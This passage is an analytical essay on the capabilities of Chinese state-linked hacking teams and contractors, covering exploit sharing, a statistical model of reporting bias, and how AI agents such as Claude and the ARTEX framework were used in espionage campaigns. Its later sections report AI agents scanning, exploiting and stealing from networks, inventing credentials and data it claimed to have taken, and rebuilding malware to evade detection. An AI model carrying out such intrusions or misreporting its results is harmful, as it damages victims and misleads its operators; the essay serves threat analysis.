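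The newsletter Natto Thoughts has used i-Soon's chats to describe an informal network for sharing exploits, which it says included Pangu Team. Pangu became famous for "jailbreaking" iPhones, which means removing Apple's restrictions on what the phone will run, and later became part of the security company Qi An Xin. Jailbreaking requires serious flaws in Apple's software, so a friend at Pangu could have given i-Soon exploits that its own staff could not have made. The chats are stronger evidence of relationships and of what the executives hoped to obtain than they are that a particular exploit changed hands and worked.

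Malware passes between groups in the same way. ShadowPad, the malware family that i-Soon may have resold, was discovered in 2017 as the tool of a small circle of hackers and later spread to other Chinese groups. SentinelOne concluded in 2021 that its developers were probably selling it privately, with extra functions sold separately.

Hackers also share access to networks they have already broken into. Trend Micro, a security company, reported in 2025 that the Chinese group Earth Estries had apparently let another group, Flax Typhoon, use its access to victims' networks. Such sharing lets a weak team into networks whose outer defences it could not get past itself. An investigator who finds the weak team's crude tools may then wrongly conclude that the same team broke in.

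### How the Exchange exploit spread in 2021

The most prominent case of several groups using the same new exploit is the attack on Microsoft Exchange servers, in which Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu are accused of taking part. Microsoft released its fixes on 2 March 2021. About a week later, the Slovak security company ESET had counted at least ten hacking groups exploiting the flaws, nearly all of them interested in espionage. Several had started before the fixes came out, so they could not have worked out the exploit by studying the fixes, as hackers can do, sometimes within days.

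Two groups might find the same flaw independently, and a Taiwanese researcher reported the main flaw to Microsoft on 5 January, around the time the first attacks began. Five groups are much less likely to do so within the same few days. A shared supplier, an MSS office that handed out the exploit, or a leak would explain the timing better. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was investigating whether one of the security partners to which it had sent sample attack code in late February had leaked it. None of these explanations is proven, but the 48-hour rule cannot be the cause because it took effect six months later.

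The episode also shows a drawback of sharing exploits. This valuable exploit drew little attention while one group used it, but after many groups began using it, thousands of servers had web shells on them, defenders everywhere were looking for intrusions, and the flaw became widely known within weeks.

### Sichuan Silence and the firewall exploits

Sophos, which makes firewalls and investigates break-ins, had an unusually good view of one supplier's work. In April 2020, hackers used a zero-day to break into about 81,000 of its firewalls around the world. Guan Tianfeng, a researcher at Sichuan Silence in Chengdu, was charged over the attack. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on him and the company, and said the company's main clients were Chinese intelligence services.

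In 2024, Sophos published its own account of a series of attacks on its products that it had followed for five years. It had traced some of the exploit development to Chengdu, where people were testing attacks on Sophos firewalls they had obtained for the purpose. The company put monitoring software on some of these firewalls and watched exploits being developed before anyone used them on customers. It concluded with high confidence that the developers had passed exploits to several state groups with different aims, tools and levels of ability.

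Sophos has a commercial interest in portraying the people who beat its products as formidable. But it saw the developers' own test machines, which is much better evidence of a shared supplier than two victims with the same malware. Its account also suggests that the researchers who report flaws are not always separate from the hackers who exploit them. In 2022 Sophos's bug-bounty programme rewarded somebody for reporting a serious flaw, and the company then found that attackers were already using it. Sophos suspected a connection between the reporter and the attackers.

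The 2020 attack on Sophos firewalls suggests that the people who find flaws may be poor at using them. A patient team could have used an exploit for such a common firewall to gain undetected access to a few valuable networks for months. The attackers used it on 81,000 devices at once, so Sophos noticed and released a fix within days.

### QTFY, a supplier that also hacked

On 26 August 2026 American authorities seized domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The Justice Department (2026) attributes both to a group called QTFY, whose members work for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. Court papers allege that the MSS paid the company and that its customers included both the MSS and the PLA. A researcher at Lumen, which had helped the FBI, called QTFY a "digital quartermaster" in The Hacker News (2026), after the officer who issues an army's supplies.

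QScan finds places to break in. It scans the internet from many rented servers, mostly outside China, and tests what it finds against a library of more than 200 exploits. On one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. QTFY has kept nearly a decade of scan results, so its staff can look up who runs a vulnerable product as soon as a new flaw becomes public, while other attackers still have to search.

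QTRouter is a relay network that mixes hacked devices with commercial proxy services and rented cloud servers. QScan found and infected some of the devices. In *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (2026), the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren points out that QTFY paid for business subscriptions to a Chinese VPN service to carry traffic back to China, apparently because that was easier than managing more hacked devices.

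The FBI, NSA and CNMF found traces of Chinese government staff using QTFY's QTRouter in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan. This is some of the clearest public evidence that one supplier serves officials in several places. QTFY also did business with an MSS unit in Guangxi that had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019, and with another unit that had dealings with a company linked to Salt Typhoon. The same offices evidently buy from several companies, some of which supply each other.

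The group sold equipment, and its members, some of them former PLA soldiers, also broke into networks and bought and sold exploits and access to victims' networks among freelance hackers. The agencies published a sample of 23 dated entries from 2018 to 2026. Eight describe scans of an organisation, such as the Department of Energy in 2018 or the Senate in 2026, followed by a failed attempt to get in. Most of the others involve attacks through flaws already listed in a public catalogue, some of them old. In August 2021, for example, the group used a 2019 flaw against a telecommunications company.

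The Justice Department's announcement listed the Senate and NASA among QTFY's "victims". But Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate*, reports that the group's 2019 attempt on NASA failed because the agency had already fixed the flaw. This is the expected result when a supplier of known exploits targets a well-maintained organisation.

Two of the entries are more worrying. In May 2024 QTFY used a flaw in a Check Point security gateway and copied data from more than 300 organisations, including American defence contractors. In September 2024 it used zero-days in an Ivanti appliance against three Department of Energy laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and other organisations. Prompt patching would not have prevented the second attack.

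It is unclear where those zero-days came from. The agencies note that the attacks took place directly after a Chinese exercise in which security companies test domestic infrastructure by attacking it, and QTFY had taken part as an attacker. Participants may bring their best exploits and can learn from each other's. QTFY may have found the flaws itself, but one episode in eight years looks more like a one-time opportunity than a regular practice. The agencies add that QTFY's members have spent the past two years working AI into their processes.

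The seizures were possible because both platforms relied on fixed domain names, but the operators can register others. Uren counts QTRouter as the third Chinese relay network that the American government has disrupted since December 2023. The first, the KV-botnet, served Volt Typhoon. The second, Raptor Train, served Flax Typhoon and also came from a Chinese technology company. A sister network of the KV-botnet has more than doubled in size since the first disruption. When the FBI took control of one of these networks, somebody tried to stop it by flooding its servers with traffic, according to the Justice Department. The attempt failed, but it suggests that the operators thought the network was worth defending.

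### What a team can borrow

Exploits are easy to lend, because a working exploit is a file with instructions. They lose their usefulness once the software's maker releases a fix, and the more teams use an exploit, the sooner somebody notices it. Suppliers and ministries therefore have reason to ration their best exploits. This may be why i-Soon's chief executive had to ask about the contest flaws, and why Volt Typhoon had a relay network that it apparently did not share. Ordinary contractors can usually expect to receive exploits late, after the best teams have used them, or in a rush when a fix is about to make them useless.

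Malware and relay networks last longer and are now everyday purchases, though a relay network is little help once its user is logged in.

Stealth inside a network is harder to transfer. An operator has to notice that a company's administrators never log in at weekends, or that a server sends its logs somewhere else, and then decide to wait. A tool can automate some of this, as BRICKSTORM's timer does, but somebody still had to notice the investigation and set the timer. A supplier can write a manual, but it cannot cover a network the supplier has never seen.

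The Sophos case comes closest to a fair test because several groups had exploits from the same source but still differed in their aims, tools and ability.

Judgement about what to steal is even harder to share, because it depends on knowing what the client needs. An MSS officer can supply some of it, as when one allegedly told Xu which researchers' mailboxes to open. Such instructions help less inside an unfamiliar company's network, where the operator has to recognise which of several thousand file stores matters before an alert prompts someone to investigate.

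A team can also hire a researcher instead of borrowing their tools. When Yuki Chen left Qihoo 360 for another company, much of Qihoo's submissions to Microsoft's programme moved there too. An ordinary contractor that recruited two or three experienced operators could improve just as quickly, though outsiders would still judge it by its old record for some time.

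## Putting the evidence together

Taken alone, the leaked files and criminal charges suggest that very few of China's hacking teams are elite, while published incident reports suggest that many are. Both could describe the same population, because careless teams are more likely to appear in a leak or an indictment, and security companies prefer to publish unusual cases.

### A hundred invented teams

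Suppose that 100 teams hack for the Chinese state, that 10 of them are elite, and that leaks and criminal charges expose 10 per cent of the elite teams and 40 per cent of the others. The exposed teams would then be 1 elite team and 36 others, so only about 3 per cent of them would be elite.

Incident responders detect 30 per cent of the 10 elite teams and publish 80 per cent of those cases, so 2.4 elite teams are published on average. They detect 80 per cent of the 90 other teams but publish only 10 per cent of those cases, which adds 7.2 teams. Elite teams therefore make up 25 per cent of the published teams, two and a half times their true share of 10 per cent.

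An analyst who knew these rates could work out the true share of elite teams. An elite team has a 24 per cent chance of appearing in a published report (30 per cent of 80 per cent), and any other team has an 8 per cent chance, so elite teams are three times as likely to appear. The reports contain one elite team for every three others, and dividing by three gives one for every nine, or 10 per cent of all teams. Leaks and charges contain one elite team for every 36 others, but elite teams are a quarter as likely to appear there, so multiplying by four again gives one for every nine.

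Malachiński mapped links between more than 300 entities in China's hacking ecosystem, including state bodies and universities, and leaks and charges have exposed only a small part of it. The real exposure rates are therefore probably well below those in the example, but only the ratio between them affects the result. If leaks and charges exposed 1 per cent of elite teams and 4 per cent of the others, about 3 per cent of the exposed teams would still look elite.

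All these rates are assumptions. The gap in publication has the best support. *A tale of two cybers*, an academic study, examined 629 reports that security companies published between 2009 and 2018. A researcher at one such company said that a case needs something unique, such as a zero-day, to become a public report. Only 13 per cent of the reports discussed attacks on civil society groups, which are typical targets for contractors like i-Soon. Reports also often leave out capable teams' simpler work. Of 57 reports on APT28, a Russian military group, only nine mentioned its phishing for passwords. The data are old and do not measure attackers' skill, so they support the direction of the gap but not its size.

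### How the answer moves

| Change to the example | Elite share in leaks and charges | Elite share in published incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 25% |
| Only 5 of the 100 teams are elite | 1% | 14% |
| 20 of the 100 teams are elite | 6% | 43% |
| Responders publish 30% of other teams' cases | 3% | 10% |
| Reports list each ordinary team under two names | 3% | 14% |
| Responders detect 10% of elite teams | 3% | 10% |
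| Responders detect 3% of elite teams | 3% | 3% |

With the original assumptions, the true share lies between the two observed ones, so an analyst could use them as lower and upper limits. This fails if responders detect fewer than 10 per cent of the elite teams, because both observed shares are then too low. In the last row, both sources give a share of 3 per cent, which an analyst might take as confirmation, although the true share is still 10 per cent.

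Nobody knows the real detection rate for elite teams, since nobody can count undetected intrusions. It could be very low, as the operation that American officials disclosed in August 2026 had lasted more than eight years. Even at 30 per cent, about seven of the ten elite teams would appear in neither source if the two kinds of exposure are unrelated.

The example also assumes that elite teams always look elite. *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains why they may not. Capable hackers have good reason to use the simplest method that will work, because it saves money and protects their best tools. The Equation group, which is probably part of the NSA, could hide malware in the internal software of hard drives, but researchers believe it did so only five times. If half the published elite teams had used only simple methods in the cases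 that responders saw, the share that looked elite would fall from 25 per cent to about 13.

### Six teams compared

A single success can therefore justify a strong grade, provided the team did the work itself. A weak grade requires more evidence, such as repeated failures or a private admission.

The table combines the leaks, charges, incident reports and government advisories. The word in brackets gives the confidence in each grade: high if several independent pieces of evidence agree, medium if there is one good body of evidence, and low if the evidence is thin or the credit might belong to a supplier or client.

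| Team | Main evidence | Finding flaws | Building tools | Staying hidden | Choosing and using data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | Leak, charges | Weak (high) | Moderate (medium) | Mixed (medium) | Mixed (high) |
| QTFY | Court papers, advisory | Unclear | Moderate (medium) | Mixed (low) | Unclear |
| Chengdu 404 (APT41) | Charges | Unclear | Strong (medium) | Mixed (medium) | Mixed (medium) |
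| APT31 | Charges | Unclear | Moderate (medium) | Moderate (medium) | Strong (low) |
| UNC5221 | Incident reports | Strong (medium) | Strong (medium) | Strong (medium) | Strong (low) |
| Volt Typhoon | Incident reports, network data | Strong (medium) | Moderate (medium) | Strong (high) | Strong (medium) |

The ability to find flaws most clearly separates an elite team from a good one, yet three of the six teams have no grade for it. The only high-confidence grade is i-Soon's, because its managers discussed what the company lacked. The strong grades for UNC5221 and Volt Typhoon would fall if a supplier turned out to have found the flaws they used. APT31's strong grade for choosing data has low confidence because MSS officers may have picked the targets.

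QTFY's tools deserve a moderate grade, more for their range than their originality. Besides its scanner and relay network, CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* lists Fast Labyrinth, an encrypted network linking victims to the group's control servers, and QTProxy, which sets up custom traffic routes. This is a lot of useful engineering, but it doesn't show that QTFY could find flaws or avoid notice inside a well-watched network.

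These six teams are not a random sample, so the table doesn't show how common each type is. Analysts disagree about that and offer four different interpretations.

### A small core and a weak majority

The first reading, Benincasa's, is that Chinese state hacking involves a few strong researchers and many contractors. His best evidence is that the research is concentrated in a few teams and people. In War on the Rocks, he notes that Qihoo 360 had at least 19 research teams, but only a handful stood out for their bug-bounty work. One of those, 360 SRC, led Chinese submissions to Android between 2017 and 2020, and two people made nearly all of its reports.

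The leaked i-Soon files offer some support. According to the American website Lawfare, i-Soon's staff believed that exploits from the Tianfu Cup reached contractors through the provincial branches of the security agencies. The staff may only have been repeating a rumour, but they worked in the industry. OODA Loop's *i-SOON Data Leak Is Interesting but Mostly Unsurprising* suggests a similar division among the hackers, in which contractors do the grunt work and more advanced state teams may build on what they collect.

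The weakness of this reading is that most of the people who break into networks could be good at it even if few people are skilled at finding flaws.

### A general rise in quality

Other analysts think Chinese groups have improved across the board. Recorded Future's *Charting China’s Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) describes state-sponsored operations as more mature, stealthy and coordinated than they were five years earlier. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Breaking Defense (2023) that "Chinese tradecraft has improved". Mandiant's researchers reached the same view after a decade of tracking, according to Industrial Cyber's *Mandiant details Chinese cyber espionage hackers evolve stealth tactics to avoid detection*.

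The evidence is strongest for hiding and speed. Hultquist told SC Magazine that researchers could once trace attacks to the towns where the PLA's hacking bureaus had offices, before most groups began using relay networks. Charrier and colleagues found that more groups now exploit flaws close to the date of disclosure, which suggests they develop exploits faster and share them more widely. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that Chinese groups exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of demonstration code being published.

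Teams can buy or borrow much of this, so it does not necessarily mean their own staff have improved. Google's yearly counts of zero-days linked to Chinese espionage groups also have not risen steadily.

Some of the improvement may come from changed incentives. RUSI's *Typhoons in Cyberspace* describes the early hacking as noisy and clumsy, but adds that the hackers faced no consequences for it. With no reason to hide, they may have been more capable than they looked, in which case comparing them with today's teams exaggerates the improvement. Even if every team did improve, the gap between the best and the rest could be as wide as before.

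### The same people doing both kinds of work

A third reading is that there is no clear line between elite teams and ordinary contractors. Skilled and unskilled people work in the same firms, which take on easy and difficult jobs as they come. RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China's Cyber Ecosystem* comes closest to this view. It traces many of the people behind APT27, RedHotel and Flax Typhoon to an earlier community of elite hackers. Recorded Future connected RedHotel to i-Soon, so i-Soon, the weakest in the table at finding flaws, has roots in the same community as better-regarded groups.

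Recruitment and training also make it harder to separate elite teams from ordinary contractors. Kozy (2022) told a US congressional commission that the MSS's advantages included provincial bureaus' recruitment of leading figures from underground hacking groups, along with better exploits and tools from its 13th Bureau. The Justice Department alleges that i-Soon taught police staff to hack without the company's help. CPO Magazine reports that former PLA employees at QTFY used their political connections to win contracts. If connections help decide who gets contracts, clients may not be choosing the most skilled firms, and good hackers may work for mediocre companies.

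*What to Think About the I-Soon Chinese Hacker Contractor Leak*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, offers two explanations for why agencies hire contractors. Agencies may lack the talent, or they may want their own staff free for other priorities. In the first case, contractors would sometimes be more skilled than the officials who hire them. The first explanation could also be true of some bureaus and the second of others.

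However, shared origins are weaker evidence than they seem. People who learned to hack together in the late 1990s have had more than 20 years to diverge, and a company's founder may no longer do any hacking. Chengdu 404 and QTFY are better evidence, because prosecutors and government agencies describe recent work of very different quality within each organisation.

### Success against weak targets

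The fourth reading is that most Chinese hacking succeeds because the victims are easy to break into. The Belfer Center paper argues more generally that observers too often treat success as proof of sophistication. In 2015 the British telecommunications company TalkTalk called a hack of its mobile sales site "sophisticated". After another breach that year, police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

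Integrity Technology Group, the Beijing company behind Flax Typhoon, fits this reading well. It ran a network of more than 200,000 hacked devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. In October 2026 American authorities seized domains used by two of its other tools. Zhang (2026) reports in *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* that the confirmed victims of its phishing tool include about 20 Taiwanese universities. The company's scanner also examined an American power company and airports in Japan and Poland, but the court filings do not establish that any of them were breached.

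Mandiant's figures support this. Kutscher reports that 32 per cent of the intrusions his company investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, so most began another way, such as with phone calls that tricked staff. The figures include attacks by criminals and by spies from every country. Even an exploit may use a flaw that the victim should have fixed months earlier.

Weak targets probably explain most of the successful intrusions but not the most worrying ones, such as the theft of the State Department's email or Volt Typhoon's use of zero-days.

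The four readings conflict less than they appear to, because each fits some abilities better than others. The idea of a small core best explains the ability to find flaws in widely used software. The rise in quality is clearest in what teams can share. The third reading fits the companies whose work is best documented, and weak targets explain why so many ordinary teams still get results.

### What would separate them

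The most useful figure would be the share of zero-day intrusions that investigators can trace to contractors. Court papers and advisories already connect several private companies to zero-days, including Shanghai Powerock, Sichuan Silence and QTFY's employer, so the share is above zero. Google's count can't be used to work it out because it links flaws to threat groups rather than employers. Investigators would also need to record who used each flaw first. The idea of a small elite core would look doubtful if contractors regularly used new flaws before anyone else, and much stronger if they nearly always received them after an elite team had finished using them.

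Analysts could spoil this test by using skill to identify the attacker. Guitton and Korzak (2013), in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*, warned that an attack's sophistication may not be enough to establish its origin. If analysts attribute every skilful intrusion to a state unit and every clumsy one to a contractor, their data will show a sharp divide in skill whether or not one exists.

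Data on staff moves would also help. Bug-bounty records show when a researcher changes employer, but there is no similar public record for operators. Names in indictments, company registrations and leaked staff lists could fill part of the gap. If people who worked for UNC5221 or Volt Typhoon had come from companies like i-Soon, and some later went back, that would support the third reading. Evidence that the two groups had separate careers would instead support a lasting divide.

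An analyst could test for a general rise in skill by following a weak team over several years and counting its mistakes inside victims' networks, such as noisy scans and reused passwords. Fewer mistakes would mean better operators. A new relay network would not count as improvement, because the team could have rented it.

Whether the weak-target reading holds depends on how ordinary teams fare against well-run organisations, but victims seldom publish attacks that failed. The entries American agencies released on QTFY are a rare exception because they include its failures. A similar record for UNC5221 would be far more informative than another report of its successes.

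## Whether AI tools close the gap

An ordinary contractor has usually needed better recruits or a generous supplier to become more capable. AI tools might be a quicker way, and in September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, argued that they already were. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic thinks AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored teams and individual hackers.

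AI tools may help ordinary contractors attack many organisations at once but do little to help them break into a single well-defended one. Attacking fifty organisations at once used to require a large staff, so it looks sophisticated even if every victim had neglected its security. The tools may also help elite teams just as much, in which case contractors would become more dangerous without catching up.

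### Undergraduates in Hunan

The Chinese case that best fits the claim that AI tools close the gap is GTG-10007, Anthropic's label for a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were computing undergraduates at a university in the province. The group used Claude to run teams of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some agents scanned foreign government networks, others tested malware, and thirteen collected public material, including American military publications, on a fixed schedule. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but names no state client.

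The most striking result came from a workflow that searched the software of network appliances for flaws, wrote exploits for them and tested the exploits on laboratory copies. In a single month it produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls "possible" zero-days. Separately, the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. Anthropic does not name the products or mention any maker confirming the flaws.

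A lab test is real evidence, because an exploit either gives control of the test machine or fails. But the test machine may run an older version of the software than customers use, and the maker may already know about the flaw. The Hunan group's count was higher than that of the bug hunter Yuki Chen, who sent Microsoft about five reports a month, but Chen knew Microsoft would check his findings, and he was searching some of the most carefully tested software in the world. Still, elite Chinese teams have often broken in through network appliances, so even a few real flaws in these devices would be valuable.

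The group's break-ins were less impressive than its research. It took student records from an education-technology company and got into a retail company's live systems. Anthropic writes that the group's hands-on work was "exclusively" on victims in China, but also says the group retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic does not explain this apparent contradiction, though an automated workflow may have taken those records without anyone working inside the agency's network. Anthropic also saw the group try exploits on appliances belonging to several governments, but does not report that any worked.

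The students were not novices. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at Qi Xin, another Chinese security company. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes the exploit operation as the work of two undergraduates, but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were students, so some of the others may have been more experienced. The case is good evidence that AI can make promising beginners much more productive, but weaker evidence that it can replace training.

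### GTG-1002 and the work left to people

In November 2025, Anthropic had described an earlier Chinese campaign. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group GTG-1002 used Claude that September against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attack, and decided which stolen passwords to use and which data to keep.

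That percentage appears to measure the amount of work, but the few decisions left to people were the ones that most needed judgement. Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to check the estimate.

As many as four of the attempted break-ins succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. That is about one target in eight, which is hard to judge without knowing how well the victims defended themselves or how a human team would have done. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* notes that Claude invented some of the data and credentials it claimed to have taken. An experienced operator can check such claims quickly, but an inexperienced one may waste days on them.

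GTG-1002 relied on publicly available tools, and The Hacker News found no sign that the group's system could develop custom malware. Just Security compares the campaign to the work of Chinese contractors, who already attack many organisations and take whatever they can get. On that view, GTG-1002 used AI to do an ordinary contractor's job faster.

Some outside researchers doubted that the campaign was very effective, and others wanted Anthropic to share more technical detail. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an American AI-risk campaign group. He praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers as Chinese-backed. Anthropic was highly confident in that attribution, partly because of the infrastructure the hackers used.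 No independent agency had confirmed it when Fox Business published the article, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation".

The operation did require someone skilled to build the system that divided an intrusion into tasks and passed them to Claude. Less than a year later, anyone could download a similar system for free.

### ARTEX

In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub as a tool for authorised security testing. The user connects ARTEX to a separate AI model, and ARTEX gives the model hacking tools and a plan that several agents carry out. The developer withdrew it in October because hackers were misusing it, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

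The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that various hackers had been using the tool since at least August, and that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI warned that people with little technical knowledge could use it to run complex operations against many targets at once. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

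Public claims about who has used ARTEX vary in strength.

| Activity | Who connects it to ARTEX | Suspected hackers | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions | FBI, CrowdStrike | A 26-year-old in China, probably seeking money | Good for the tool, less certain for the person, no known state link |
| Attack on the software company ConnectWise and its customers | Microsoft | Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | Good: Microsoft published detailed evidence, and ConnectWise broadly agrees |
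| Attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries | CrowdStrike | Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Good: CrowdStrike recovered the operator's instructions |
| Breaches involving the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture | US officials quoted by the New York Times | Hackers linked to China | Alleged: the evidence is not public |

*China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, a Tom's Hardware article on Microsoft's account of Storm-0940, describes how more than 151,000 automated password guesses against 327 accounts all failed. The hackers got in with credentials stolen from ConnectWise's cloud applications, which its customers' systems already trusted. Nobody has explained how they stole them. APT10 was also breaking in through trusted suppliers years before such AI tools existed.

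The hackers used these credentials to try to sign in to the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* correctly describes these as attempts, though some coverage of the FBI alert said all 2,250 organisations were breached. The security company Huntress saw attempts at almost 1,000 organisations and successful sign-ins at more than 300. It also noticed that the attack went through its victims in sorted order, which suggested an ordinary script working from a list. AI may therefore have contributed less to that step than the speed suggests. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that most of the wider campaign's targeting failed, though the group gained lasting, high-level access at many organisations.

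Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked its 200 targets within 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives a figure of about 140, which the company told the news site CyberScoop. The higher figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack had worked. At one Greek government body, the agents used authentication keys that the organisation had probably never replaced, taken from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory.

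According to a New York Times report of 4 December, relayed in Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*, officials suspect that China-linked hackers used ARTEX in several recent breaches of government systems. The CIA system was unclassified, and investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive. The FBI's November alert did not connect ARTEX to these breaches or blame China for them, and Microsoft's findings do not establish that Storm-0940 was involved. The Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as "politically motivated disinformation". The officials may have strong evidence, but nobody outside the government can yet examine it.

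According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, which also relays New York Times reporting, ARTEX works largely by flooding targets with attempts to exploit known flaws that the targets have not fixed. Installing fixes should stop many of these attacks, but it would not have stopped the ones that used ConnectWise's stolen credentials or the Greek body's old keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the tool is particularly good at finding overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services. Most large organisations have some of these, and an agent can easily check them all, whereas a human team might not bother. If ARTEX did get hackers into systems connected to the FBI, the most likely explanation is a neglected system of this kind.

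### Skill and risk in 832 banned accounts

Case studies cannot show whether skill matters less than before, and Anthropic acknowledges that those in its September report are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written for Anthropic, takes a broader approach by analysing 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

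Technical sophistication was one component of the score, and its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that sophistication accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other components. The number of hacking techniques an account used was an equally poor guide. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 but used a similar range of techniques to many medium-risk accounts.

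A better sign of high risk was using AI inside a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move from one machine to another, and their average risk score was 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

The study is good evidence that, among people Anthropic caught, skilled users were not much more worrying than unskilled ones. The score reflects how concerning the misuse was, not whether attacks succeeded, and can be high even without an identified victim. The sample may also leave out the most skilled hackers, who could avoid detection or run a model on their own computers. If so, the accounts would be more alike in skill than hackers in general, which would tend to weaken the correlation. There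 is also no comparable figure from before AI tools, so the study cannot show that skill used to predict risk better.

By contrast, Arete, a company that responds to break-ins, concludes from one campaign that AI makes attacks more efficient at scale but does not replace skill in exploiting systems (*Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*).

### How much AI lifts each ability

AI could change the ability to find flaws more than any of the other abilities, but the evidence is still thin. Ordinary operators can now match known flaws to vulnerable systems quickly. In the best confirmed example involving a new flaw in Anthropic's September report, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. In China, AI could be most useful to provincial offices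 that receive flaws through the state's channels but lack people to turn them into working attacks.

Elite teams also benefit from AI tools. UNC5221 may have stolen the source code of several software companies, and a model can read far more of it than a small staff could. Experienced researchers can also tell a promising flaw from a false alarm, so they waste less time on the model's mistakes. The effect of AI tools depends heavily on which models hackers can get. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Guru and colleagues describe an early version of Mythos as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

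AI most clearly helps ordinary operators build tools. In the study of banned accounts, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop hacking capabilities, mostly malware. Custom malware is therefore weaker evidence of an elite team than it was a few years ago. But capable teams can use the same help. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild any that was detected until it no longer was. None of the Chinese cases shows an ordinary contractor using AI to build anything as durable as BRICKSTORM.

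AI tools have so far helped hackers least with staying hidden. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that can trigger alerts. According to The Vanguard USA, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person typing commands in a victim's network might manage 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. This speed can make up for the noise if a company checks its alerts only once a day, because the intruders may finish before anyone looks. It would help much less against a company whose staff monitor alerts overnight.

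More skilled operators can direct the agents towards stealth. One of Vapor Panda's operators told the agents to find Windows computers that lacked CrowdStrike's monitoring software. Help Net Security also describes a separate campaign by Chinese-speaking hackers against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The hackers broke in by hand, looked around for a day and then chose to do nothing for two weeks. They then installed an AI agent, which sped up the work, and took over the network's main administrator accounts in three or four days.

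Meyers described Vapor Panda as an already sophisticated group that had gained the ability to attack hundreds of organisations at once, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI helps a capable team than that it closes the gap.

A model can now do much of the reading and translation of stolen data that i-Soon and Hainan Xiandun needed people for. GTG-1002 had Claude sort one technology company's data by its value as intelligence, but Claude also invented results, so somebody still has to check its work. When choosing what to steal, a contractor with vague instructions gains less from AI than a team that works closely with its intelligence service. The Russian group knew it wanted drone technology, and spent several days taking apart a stolen vision system to learn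 how it worked.

### What AI developers gain from these findings

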